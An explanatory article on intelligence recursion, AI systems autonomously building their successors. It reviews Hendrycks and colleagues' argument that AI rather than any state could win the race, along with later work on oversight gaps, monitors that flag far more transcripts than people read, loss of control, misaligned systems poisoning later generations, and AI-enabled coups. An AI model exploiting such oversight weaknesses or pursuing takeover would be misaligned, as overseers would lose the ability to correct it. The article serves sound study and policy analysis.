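# Intelligence recursion: why no state may control AI that designs its successors

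## What an intelligence recursion is

An intelligence recursion is a period in which AI systems do AI research on their own. A large population of them designs, builds and tests the next generation, which then designs its own successors. No company or government has reported one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term in March 2025 for "fully autonomous AI research and development". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They treated it as a matter of national security because a state might start a recursion to overtake its rivals and then find it could not control the result.

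Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is an older and wider term for AI helping to build better AI, however much of the work people still do. Writers use the term loosely. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied it to AI that only speeds up AI development, while *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserved it for a system that can design its own successor unaided. The wide sense is more useful because it leaves "recursion" free to mean AI development without people. An intelligence explosion is a recursion that runs fast enough and far enough to take AI well beyond human abilities. The expected result is superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

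### Where people decide in the making of a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Work on one starts with a researcher's idea for improving the next model, such as a new training method or a different mix of data. Someone then writes the code and tries the idea on a small model, where a failed test uses little compute (computing power, mostly from specialised chips). *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate compute. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets.

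The ideas that survive go into a large training run. Thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts text well. Further training then rewards good answers until the model solves problems and behaves roughly as the company wants. Testers check what the finished model can do and whether it misbehaves. If the people in charge are satisfied with the results, the company releases the model, often to its own researchers before the public.

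*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, tracks three parts of this work separately: doing it, checking it and making decisions about it. Checking happens throughout. Colleagues read code before it joins the shared codebase, and staff look at some of what automated monitors flag as suspicious. Most decisions come at the start and the end. At the start, someone chooses which questions to investigate and which experiments to run. Later, someone senior decides whether to approve steps that would be costly or hard to undo, such as starting an expensive training run, releasing a model inside or outside the company, or loosening the oversight of AI agents (AI systems that use tools and work through long tasks by themselves).

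### From assistant to autonomous researcher

When AI is an assistant, a person does the research and gives the AI small parts of it. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's staff asked chatbots for snippets of code, copied the output into their text editors, and made every choice and every check themselves.

At the next stage, AI does most of the work under human direction. A person supplies a goal and the AI finds the method. Anthropic published a project of this kind in April 2026. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week or so. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using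 roughly $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric but contributed little else. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, so the project is better evidence that AI can do most of the research than that its findings generalize. Much of the research work at leading companies is already at this stage.

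Fully autonomous AI research would remove the remaining human role. Only this last stage is a recursion, and there is no known example of it yet. In a small experiment described in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer, working as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. The AI did so from a single prompt, and when Conitzer asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. But the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, and a person had chosen the goal and asked for the second round. In a recursion, the AI systems would choose the goal themselves, build something better than themselves and pass the work on without being asked.

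The boundary depends on whether people or the AI choose the objectives. On the five-level scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical paper on an open AI model for mathematics and search, AI at level four works independently within objectives that people set, and AI at level five also identifies the objectives. Pistillo and colleagues apply a stricter test, under which the handover is complete once humans no longer direct, execute, review or authorise any of the work. They report that frontier companies expect to reach that point in 2027 or 2028. Axios reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

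A sceptic can answer that choosing problems is the part that matters, and that AI may never do it well. Anthropic grants that the question is open, but argues that breakthroughs are years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, which it says its models already do well. Toner and colleagues put setting research directions at the top of their ladder of tasks, and say that data on AI doing it may therefore stay scarce until shortly before full automation.

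### A population, not one program

The idea is much older than the name. Alan Turing argued in 1951 that once a machine could match people, it would soon overtake "our feeble powers". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good explained how this could happen. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good did not claim to know how the later machines would work.

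Building a better AI model today usually means training a new one, after much work on ideas, code and experiments. Some later writers instead pictured a single program that rewrites its own code and gets smarter with each edit. That picture doesn't fit today's models well, because their abilities sit in a vast array of numbers produced by training, and nobody knows how to improve those numbers line by line. Developing a new model takes a team, and a team of AIs could be very large because a finished model is easy to copy. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace, and then 10,000 copies of it. Multiplying the two numbers gives the pace of a million researchers working around the clock. The real gain would be far smaller, since the copies would share a limited stock of chips for their experiments, and Hendrycks and colleagues use a much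 lower figure in their argument.

Thousands of AI systems would divide up the work, exchange results and differ from one generation to the next, so an inspector could not certify them just once, like a single piece of software. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling them to steering a large institution that can drift away from its mission.

A recursion may not end in an explosion. Toner and colleagues describe one future in which every gain in AI research speeds up the next, and human involvement drops towards zero. In another, which could be a recursion that fizzles, research becomes ever more automated but each round yields less, and AI's abilities level off early. Full automation might also never arrive, because some task that AI cannot do could hold back everything else, an effect computer scientists call Amdahl's law, or because progress could keep creating new kinds of work that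 only people can do. The experts at the workshop reached no consensus, and they doubted that evidence gathered beforehand would settle the matter.

### Oversight, alignment and loss of control

Human oversight means that people understand what AI systems are doing and can correct or stop them in time. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), warned that people may remain free to criticise a machine but do so long after their criticism could have helped. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar delay in a recent case at OpenAI. An automated monitor flagged an AI system's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

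The volume of AI output is a separate difficulty. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that it threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too advanced for people to follow, which is the problem researchers had long expected. Pistillo and colleagues say that monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them.

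Oversight can also exist formally but have no effect. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding whether to release someone on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the person "high-risk". The judge has full authority to disagree but may never use it. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a fairly simple system in a setting they know well, people would presumably find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that vouches for an even more capable successor. This is an analogy, not a measurement of how often judges defer, but AI researchers describe something similar in their own work. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), researchers who kept authority over AI-run work write that each decision rested on a longer chain of that work than one person could inspect closely. They fear that people may end up as reviewers who can only say "yes".

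To test whether human approvers catch flawed proposals, Pistillo and colleagues suggest mixing deliberately flawed ones with real ones and counting how many the approvers reject. American airport security does something similar when it projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. No frontier company has published a comparable test of the people who back up its automated monitors.

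The judge's position also makes it harder to say what counts as a recursion. Conitzer describes a working group in October 2026 that had to consider whether a process would still count as RSI if AI did all the work and people only approved the steps, or only kept supplying hardware. Approval formally keeps the research under human direction, but if nobody ever refuses, it changes nothing, and a recursion could begin without anyone deciding to start it.

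Alignment, a different kind of protection, means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A well-aligned system would do acceptable work even when nobody is watching. Alignment therefore matters most where oversight is weakest, but no company can yet guarantee it.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Delegating work to AI does not by itself amount to loss of control, because people may keep real decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues use "bounded" for lesser failures that do great damage but that people can still contain, perhaps at great cost. Hendrycks and colleagues describe several ways people could lose control completely. A society could gradually become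 dependent on automation that it is afraid to switch off, or someone could release a dangerous system on purpose. Control could also be lost by accident, and their example is an intelligence recursion, in which automated research advances faster than its own safeguards.

### The argument in four links

The case against starting a recursion runs as a chain:

1. The loop speeds up. AI systems build better AI researchers, which build their own successors sooner.
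2. Oversight falls behind. People cannot read, understand and stop the work at the pace at which it happens.
3. Safeguards fail. Alignment methods and monitors that work imperfectly on one generation do not hold for the generations that follow.
4. Rivalry stops anyone from waiting. Each company or state fears that another will start first, and so accepts a danger that it would otherwise refuse.

Weaker oversight does not by itself bring failed safeguards with it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight that people achieve, and allows that automation could narrow the gap as well as widen it, since AI can also power new tools for checking. Sienicki and Sienicki put a related idea in symbols:

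G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI stands for what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control for the capacity of people, institutions and technical systems to understand, constrain and interrupt them. If C_AI grows faster than C_control, the gap G widens. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand and can't be used for calculation. The gap may also be unsafe already without widening, or may widen harmlessly for a while if existing safeguards have margin to spare.

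Rivalry concerns why anyone would begin a recursion, while speed, oversight and safeguards concern what happens once it is under way. A state that doubted its safeguards would have good reason to hold off, provided it could be sure that its rivals were holding off too.

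## The 2025 argument that AI, not a state, would win the race

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect states to refrain from starting a recursion. They argue that rivalry could push a state into starting one, that its safeguards would probably fail, and that "the final victory" might then go "not to any state, but to the AIs themselves". The argument takes up little more than a page. It includes no experiments and does not quantify the danger, so its strength depends almost entirely on whether each step leads to the next.

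### A decade of development in a year

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a team of 10,000 fast AI researchers that would do the work of a million people, but they assume that overall AI progress would speed up only tenfold. They do not derive this figure, which is a low guess that allows for most of the extra labour being wasted. Even at that rate, ten years of AI development would fit into one.

If a company takes six months to develop each generation of AI, working ten times faster would shorten the cycle to about 18 days, or 20 generations a year. A four-week safety review fits easily into a six-month cycle. In an 18-day cycle, the next generation would be ready before the review ended, and work on the one after that would be more than half done. A company board that meets every three months would have five new generations to consider at each meeting.

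Generations might not get that short, because a single training run can take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). Developers might get around this by improving one model repeatedly after its main training, or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either would help. If the cycle stayed at six months, a tenfold speed-up would put each new model about five years ahead of the last at today's pace of progress. Reviewers would still have six months, but they would have to judge each model with tests designed for a much weaker one.

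In both cases oversight falls behind unless it speeds up too. Reviewers could speed it up to some extent by using AI themselves. But people would then depend on some AI systems to check whether others were safe, and Chan and colleagues describe reliable oversight by AI as an unsolved problem.

### Two limits on control

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that people could control a recursion, partly because existing safeguards are not reliable enough. Control has to begin with the first generation, because those systems design their successors and could pass on their own faults. Chan and colleagues go further and warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of later models.

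A success rate that sounds reassuring for one model may be poor protection over a year of recursion, because the risk of failure accumulates with each generation. If safeguards had a 95% chance of holding in each generation, independently of the others, they would have about a 36% chance of holding through 20. The 95% figure is illustrative, and real generations would not be independent, since a well-behaved model might build an even better-behaved successor.

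Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, shares the doubt about safeguards. He wrote in 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at top speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). This is one expert's judgement about ordinary scaling, but full-speed recursion would presumably place greater demands on the same safeguards.

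The other reason is that a recursion cannot be tested at full scale beforehand. Engineers usually learn to make a technology safe by trying it, watching it fail and fixing it. The later stages of a recursion would involve AI systems that do not exist yet, and a full-scale rehearsal of those stages would itself be a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a recursion went wrong, people could not return to a safer arrangement, so there may be only one chance to get it right. Developers could learn something about how faults spread by experimenting with weak models on isolated computers, but they would learn much less about systems more capable than the people watching them.

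From these two limits, Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that losing control of a "full-throttle" recursion is "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing technical safeguards. They add that the resulting AI might be as hard for people to contain as an adult would be for a group of three-year-olds. The comparison leaves out that developers, unlike the three-year-olds, try to shape what the AI pursues. Much therefore depends on alignment, and on whether it would survive being passed from one generation of AI to the next.

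### Control as a continuing process

Hendrycks and colleagues think researchers cannot solve control of a recursion once, publish the method and apply it to every later generation. They call steering such a fast-changing population of AI systems a "wicked problem", meaning one that has no clear boundaries or criteria for success, and in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They classify getting current AI to follow instructions as a "tame" problem, because researchers can define success and run experiments until they reach it.

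A monitor might catch every known way in which the fifth generation cheats. By the eighth, the systems may have abilities that did not exist when the monitor was built, and may divide the work differently. The developers would have to look for new failures, change the monitor and check that the change worked, then repeat this for the ninth. Hendrycks and colleagues want safeguards to evolve alongside the AI in this way, and quote the mathematician John von Neumann: "All unstable processes we shall control."

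This is hard to reconcile with their claim that there may be only one chance. Continual correction means making mistakes and recovering from them, so the mistakes have to be small enough to survive and far enough apart for people to respond. An 18-day cycle leaves little time for that. If both claims are right, they count most strongly against speed. A recursion that stopped after every generation until people understood the result would still be dangerous, but each stop would give them an opportunity to correct something.

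### The lure of strategic monopoly

A state might take the risk anyway because the military advantage AI could bring looks so large. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. An AI-designed cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a rival's critical infrastructure might be enough to achieve this. A strategic monopoly would remove the nuclear threat too and give the state complete dominance over its rivals.

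Nuclear deterrence works because a country that suffers an attack can strike back. AI might take that ability away by locating hidden submarines or mobile missile launchers, or by making missile defence effective. Superintelligence could also speed up every later military invention. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, even a recursion that fell short of an intelligence explosion could bring technological dominance if it outpaced rivals, and the first state to start might keep its lead for years or indefinitely.

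None of these weapons exists, and building one would take more than a clever design. Making the ocean transparent, for example, would presumably take many sensors and a way to read them. Chan and colleagues note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The size of the advantage is therefore speculative, but the temptation is less so, because leaders only have to believe that a rival might get there first. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise, and that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

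Hendrycks and colleagues expect the same fear to raise the risks that governments will accept. During the Cold War, the slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the view that defeat would be worse than the risk of nuclear war. In an AI race, officials could decide to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. That figure describes what officials might accept, and the actual risk might be higher or lower. The risk also grows with the number of competing powers. If two powers each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19%. They call this "global Russian roulette".

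### Compton's three in a million

They contrast this gamble with a story from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. In their telling, after the defeat of Nazi Germany, scientists feared that the first device might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable. Compton set the limit at three in a million, calculations put the risk below that, and the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues want the accepted risk of losing control of AI to stay near the same level.

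The figure of three in a million goes back to an interview that Compton gave the writer Pearl Buck in 1959, fourteen years after the test. But in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Horgan reports Buck as saying that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at "slightly less" than one in three million. That is about a ninth of the figure Hendrycks and colleagues give, and they describe theirs as a limit Compton set, not odds he calculated. The figures may have been scrambled in one of the versions.

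The timing is doubtful too. Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire?* says that the physicist Hans Bethe's calculations had settled the question years before the test in July 1945, so the fear probably didn't arise after Germany's defeat that May. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and that he had found unjustified assumptions in the Edward Teller calculations that had raised the alarm. Teller and two colleagues later concluded that there was no danger, even if the bomb got far hotter than they expected.

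Compton's other remark to Buck, that it was "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run the chance of ending mankind, may suit the argument better than the number does. It is the opposite of "Better dead than Red". As Compton remembered it, he would have accepted defeat by the worst enemy he could imagine rather than take a small chance of killing everyone, whereas the officials in the AI race would take that chance to avoid defeat.

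Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its alignment work, thinks the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade is above 10%, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Hubinger was speaking about AI in general, so his estimate does not measure the risk of a recursion. It does suggest how far current expectations are from Compton's standard of three in a million, since a 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

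Physicists could apply such a limit to the bomb because they could work out whether the air would burn from how hot the bomb might get and how atomic nuclei behave. No comparable theory gives the odds of losing control of AI systems that have yet to be designed. A government that took a limit of three in a million seriously could not show that a recursion met it, or even came close, and would have to refuse permission until someone found a way to calculate the odds.

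### Where the argument holds

The conclusion applies only to a recursion that runs at full speed, does not soon level off, and is started by states that have not coordinated. Hendrycks and colleagues state these conditions, but their most quotable line is broader, and a reader could easily come away thinking that every recursion ends in AI's victory.

If the recursion levelled off early, people would have time to catch up with it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that even improvements that are not explosive could put a state ahead of its rivals. A state therefore has the best chance of winning if the recursion is modest, because it could gain a useful lead before its AI became too capable to control. But nobody could be sure beforehand that the recursion would stay modest, and a state that had gained a lead would be reluctant to stop the recursion.

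Coordination would remove a reason for using the safeguards before they were ready, though it would not improve them. Two states that could trust each other to wait might spend years on alignment and proceed only when the risk looked acceptable to both. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would wait voluntarily, since each would suspect the other of secret work. They also expect treaties to fail without verification and the threat of force.

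Even where all the conditions hold, "highly likely" remains a judgement. Unreliable safeguards and a lack of full-scale tests are good reasons to refuse to vouch for a recursion, but they do not by themselves show that it would fail. To conclude that it would probably go wrong, one also needs some reason to think that uncontrolled development tends towards bad outcomes. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the speed of the process and the difficulty of controlling something more intelligent than oneself. Both are reasonable grounds for worry, but neither establishes how likely a bad outcome is.

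Losing control of AI does not guarantee that AI would "win" in any ordinary sense. The systems might have no common goal and no interest in ruling anyone. They might work against one another, or pursue badly chosen objectives that nobody could correct. The state that started the recursion would still have lost the ability to decide what happened next, whether or not anything else had gained it.

### If a state or a small group kept control

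Hendrycks and colleagues allow that a state could win the race. In their summary, they warn that a state may lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or may keep control and threaten the survival of its rivals. Their diagram of possible results for an American superintelligence project includes a path where the project outpaces China and stays under control, leading to escalation between the two countries. They also compare a state that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and suggest that AI-driven surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Such a state would have won the race, so a flat claim that no state could win contradicts their own account.

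It is also unclear who "the state" would be. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the government running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. If AI did their jobs and followed orders, the plotters would need far fewer supporters. The winner of an AI race could then be a handful of people in a government or a company, with their country's other citizens among the losers.

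Better alignment makes this more likely unless someone also settles whose orders the AI should follow. A system that does exactly what its users intend is safer in one way, but it would also reliably help a user who intends a coup. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published the same month as *Superintelligence Strategy*, lists AI-enabled autocracies and new weapons of mass destruction among the developments that would force hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. People would still have to make those decisions even if alignment were solved. Chan and colleagues suggest precautions such as requiring AI systems to follow the law and using AI tools to strengthen the checks between branches of government.

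The two dangers may be harder to separate than this suggests. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at LessWrong, an online forum, argued that people who attempted such a coup would also make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power for itself, because they would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. But the commenter also noted that if AI took over a country and then handed it to the person who gave the order, alignment would seem to be working. A would-be dictator would not know until after the attempt whether the AI would hand over power.

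The defensible version of the 2025 argument is that no state could count on winning. A government that starts a full-speed recursion is betting that its safeguards will hold through every generation of AI and that the people giving the orders will stay answerable to it. Its rivals have reason to fear the attempt whether it succeeds or fails, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope to turn that shared fear into deterrence.

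### What company researchers added in September 2026

The paper by Chan and colleagues appeared eighteen months after *Superintelligence Strategy*. Its 22 authors include Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited researchers in AI. Davidson, who also wrote about coups, was another author. Dawn Song signed as a Berkeley professor but was by then also a vice president for AI research at Meta (Chow 2026, *Meta's new AI research chief says agents are next big real-world milestone*). Some of the people giving the warning therefore worked at companies that were automating AI research.

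Its conclusion is weaker than the one from 2025. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, even if people still do some of the work. They say that an explosion could happen and could severely increase the risk of losing control, but they do not say that loss of control is highly likely, and they give no probability. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, likewise reported that Chan and colleagues considered an explosion far from certain. Agreement from leading researchers makes the danger harder to dismiss, but that agreement does not extend to the stronger claim from 2025.

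Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunities to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. Even a slow recursion could therefore weaken oversight if it lasted long enough for the people in charge to fall out of practice. Song told the Wall Street Journal that people could no longer monitor AI agents' work without the help of AI, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*, a report on the South Korean site inews24.

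The paper also treats the erosion of checks on power as a danger in its own right. Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none can vastly out-think and out-execute the rest. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and rivals who foresaw this could be tempted to strike first. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the spread of AI to other countries and companies could help preserve the balance. How much it would help depends on how quickly rivals could catch up, and a fast recursion would give them less time.

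Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the AI workforce that Hendrycks and colleagues imagined. They start with the roughly 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that language models produce) that OpenAI's computers could generate in a day. They divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model uses on a task that would take a human researcher a working day. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. The million in the 2025 example looks cautious by comparison. But the estimate assumes that AI as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts only labour, though research needs much more than that.

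They also calculate that progress might become ten times as fast about a year and a half after AI research becomes fully automated. AI would then advance as far in five weeks or so as it now does in a year. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed the tenfold speed-up, but in this calculation it builds up gradually, so governments and companies might have some months to notice and react if they were watching for it.

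The result holds only if the growing AI workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of finding new improvements. Data from three subfields of AI research suggest that it would, but in two of them the range of uncertainty includes the opposite. Compute was also growing quickly in the years the data cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from more chips. Other omissions lower the estimates. For example, most leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training.

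Chan and colleagues left several possible bottlenecks out of the calculation. The limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as models grow, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Training data could run short in fields such as biology, where feedback may have to come from slow and costly work in the real world. Some research tasks may be hard to automate and hold up the rest. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much long training runs and other steps that take time would slow progress.

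## How fast AI generations could follow one another: Toby Ord's model

The time available to check each generation of AI depends on what makes the generations speed up. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed a tenfold acceleration. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord mathematically models a loop in which each AI system helps to build a better one. He finds that progress could become dangerously fast. But the most extreme outcome, a progress curve that rises vertically, would require generation times to shrink towards zero, which he thinks is very unlikely.

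### The growth equation

Many recent models of an intelligence explosion come down to one equation:

rate of change of A = k × A^r

A measures how good the AI is, and k sets the overall pace. The rate of change is the amount A gains per year, not the percentage by which it grows. If r is exactly 1, the gain is proportional to A, so A grows exponentially, by a steady percentage, like savings at compound interest. If r is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises. If r is above 1, the percentage keeps rising, and a graph of A against time becomes vertical at a definite date.

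Mathematicians call that date a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable then. The equation would stop fitting reality before that date, but until then it might fit well over an enormous range of abilities.

The value of r depends on how research works. The economist Charles Jones proposed a model of research in 1995 that Ord and others apply to AI:

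rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, some of them try the same ideas or get in one another's way, so λ is usually lower. With λ = 0.5, it takes four times the labour to double the pace. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. The larger β is, the more each advance adds to the work needed for the next one, because the easy improvements get used up.

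If AI does all the research, the amount of labour depends on A itself. Suppose A measures efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of compute can supply. If C is the compute available, then L = C × A. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

rate of change of A = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = (δ × C^λ) × A^(1+λ−β)

If compute stays fixed, everything in the brackets is a constant, k. The equation then has its original form, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when λ is larger than β, because the growing workforce more than makes up for the increasing difficulty of the work.

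If λ = 0.5 and β = 0.3, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which raises research output by about 41%. It also makes ideas harder to find, which cuts the percentage growth from any given output by about 19%. Together, these effects raise the percentage growth rate by about 15%. If β is 0.7 instead, r is 0.8. Each doubling then cuts the growth from any given output by about 38%, and the percentage growth rate falls by about 13% overall.

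Let A start at 1 and let k be 1 per year. For r = 1.2, the solution is A = 1 / (1 − 0.2t)^5, where t is time in years. After four years the bracket equals 0.2, so A is 5^5, or 3,125. After five years the bracket equals zero and the curve is vertical. For r = 0.8, the solution is A = (1 + 0.2t)^5, which gives about 19 after four years.

| Years | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
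| 1 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 12.9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 32 | 148 | vertical |

The three curves are hard to tell apart for the first year, so working out r from early data would require very good measurements.

A here stands for efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour and leaves out AI becoming more intelligent. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound because AI researchers could work on intelligence as well.

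### Improvement comes in rounds

The equation also treats improvement as continuous, as if every tiny gain in A immediately helped produce the next one. Real AI research goes in rounds, because a better model design can't contribute to research until someone has trained the model. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with a series of steps and asks how long each takes. This is the generation time, a term biologists use for the average age of parents when their children are born.

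The steps slow growth considerably in the worked example. If r is still 1.2 but a new generation arrives only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 4.3 and 10, and reaches about 26 after four years. With a new generation every six months, it reaches about 72 in the same time, compared with 3,125 in the continuous version. Neither stepped curve ever becomes vertical, because a finite number of finite steps cannot add up to infinity.

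A vertical curve needs infinitely many steps before some date. Ord's Singularity Theorem gives the exact requirement. A goes to infinity in a finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The improvements in A add up to an infinite total.

The second condition is easy to meet. Adding 1 to A in every round is enough, and the gains can get smaller, provided they don't shrink too quickly. The first is much harder. If the generation times are half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on, infinitely many generations fit into one year. If they are 12 months, 6 months, 4 months and 3 months, with the nth generation taking 12/n months, they also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the improvement in each round.

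In 1985, Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, described a case that does meet both conditions. Computer chips had been doubling in speed at regular intervals. Suppose AI researchers running on those chips took over the work of improving them. If the first doubling took two years, the researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the second in one year. The third would take half a year. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

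Ord considers the example instructive but impractical. Past doublings needed ever more labour and money, factories can only bring in new chips so fast, and physics sets an ultimate limit. Other loops have their own minimum times. Replacing the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model) takes months. An AI can redesign its scaffold (the software around a model that lets it use tools and work in steps) in seconds, but Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same.

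Growth can still be faster than exponential without a singularity. Suppose each generation always takes exactly a year and adds A² to A. If A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million.

Ord finds a different sequence plausible. Progress would first continue at a human pace, then accelerate as AI takes over the research and the time between generations falls. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth would be exponential and very fast, then level off as AI approaches some limit on what it can do.

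The theorem is less useful as a guide to danger. If the nth generation takes 12/n months, there is no singularity, but the 83rd generation would still arrive after about five years and take about four days. People trying to supervise it would get little comfort from knowing that the curve never becomes vertical. Ord similarly argues that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring many of the dangers without changing the shape of the curve.

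Observers also couldn't tell from a few years of growth data whether a singularity lies ahead, because that depends on how generation times change later. For example, if growth rose from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%, it would be faster than exponential, but that pattern could continue forever without a singularity.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Whether growth accelerates depends on λ and β. Researchers can't use past progress to measure each one separately, because A has no natural unit, but they can estimate the ratio λ/β. If the ratio is above 1, Ord's r is too. The worked example had ratios of about 1.7 and 0.7.

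Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the ratio with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings instead take three papers and 4.5 papers, the times are 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and progress accelerates. An explosion therefore requires each doubling to take less than twice as much research as the last.

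To estimate the ratio, researchers compare how fast software has improved with how fast the effort put into it has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, set a new estimate beside earlier ones:

| What improved | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
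| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Efficiency of AI models, Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

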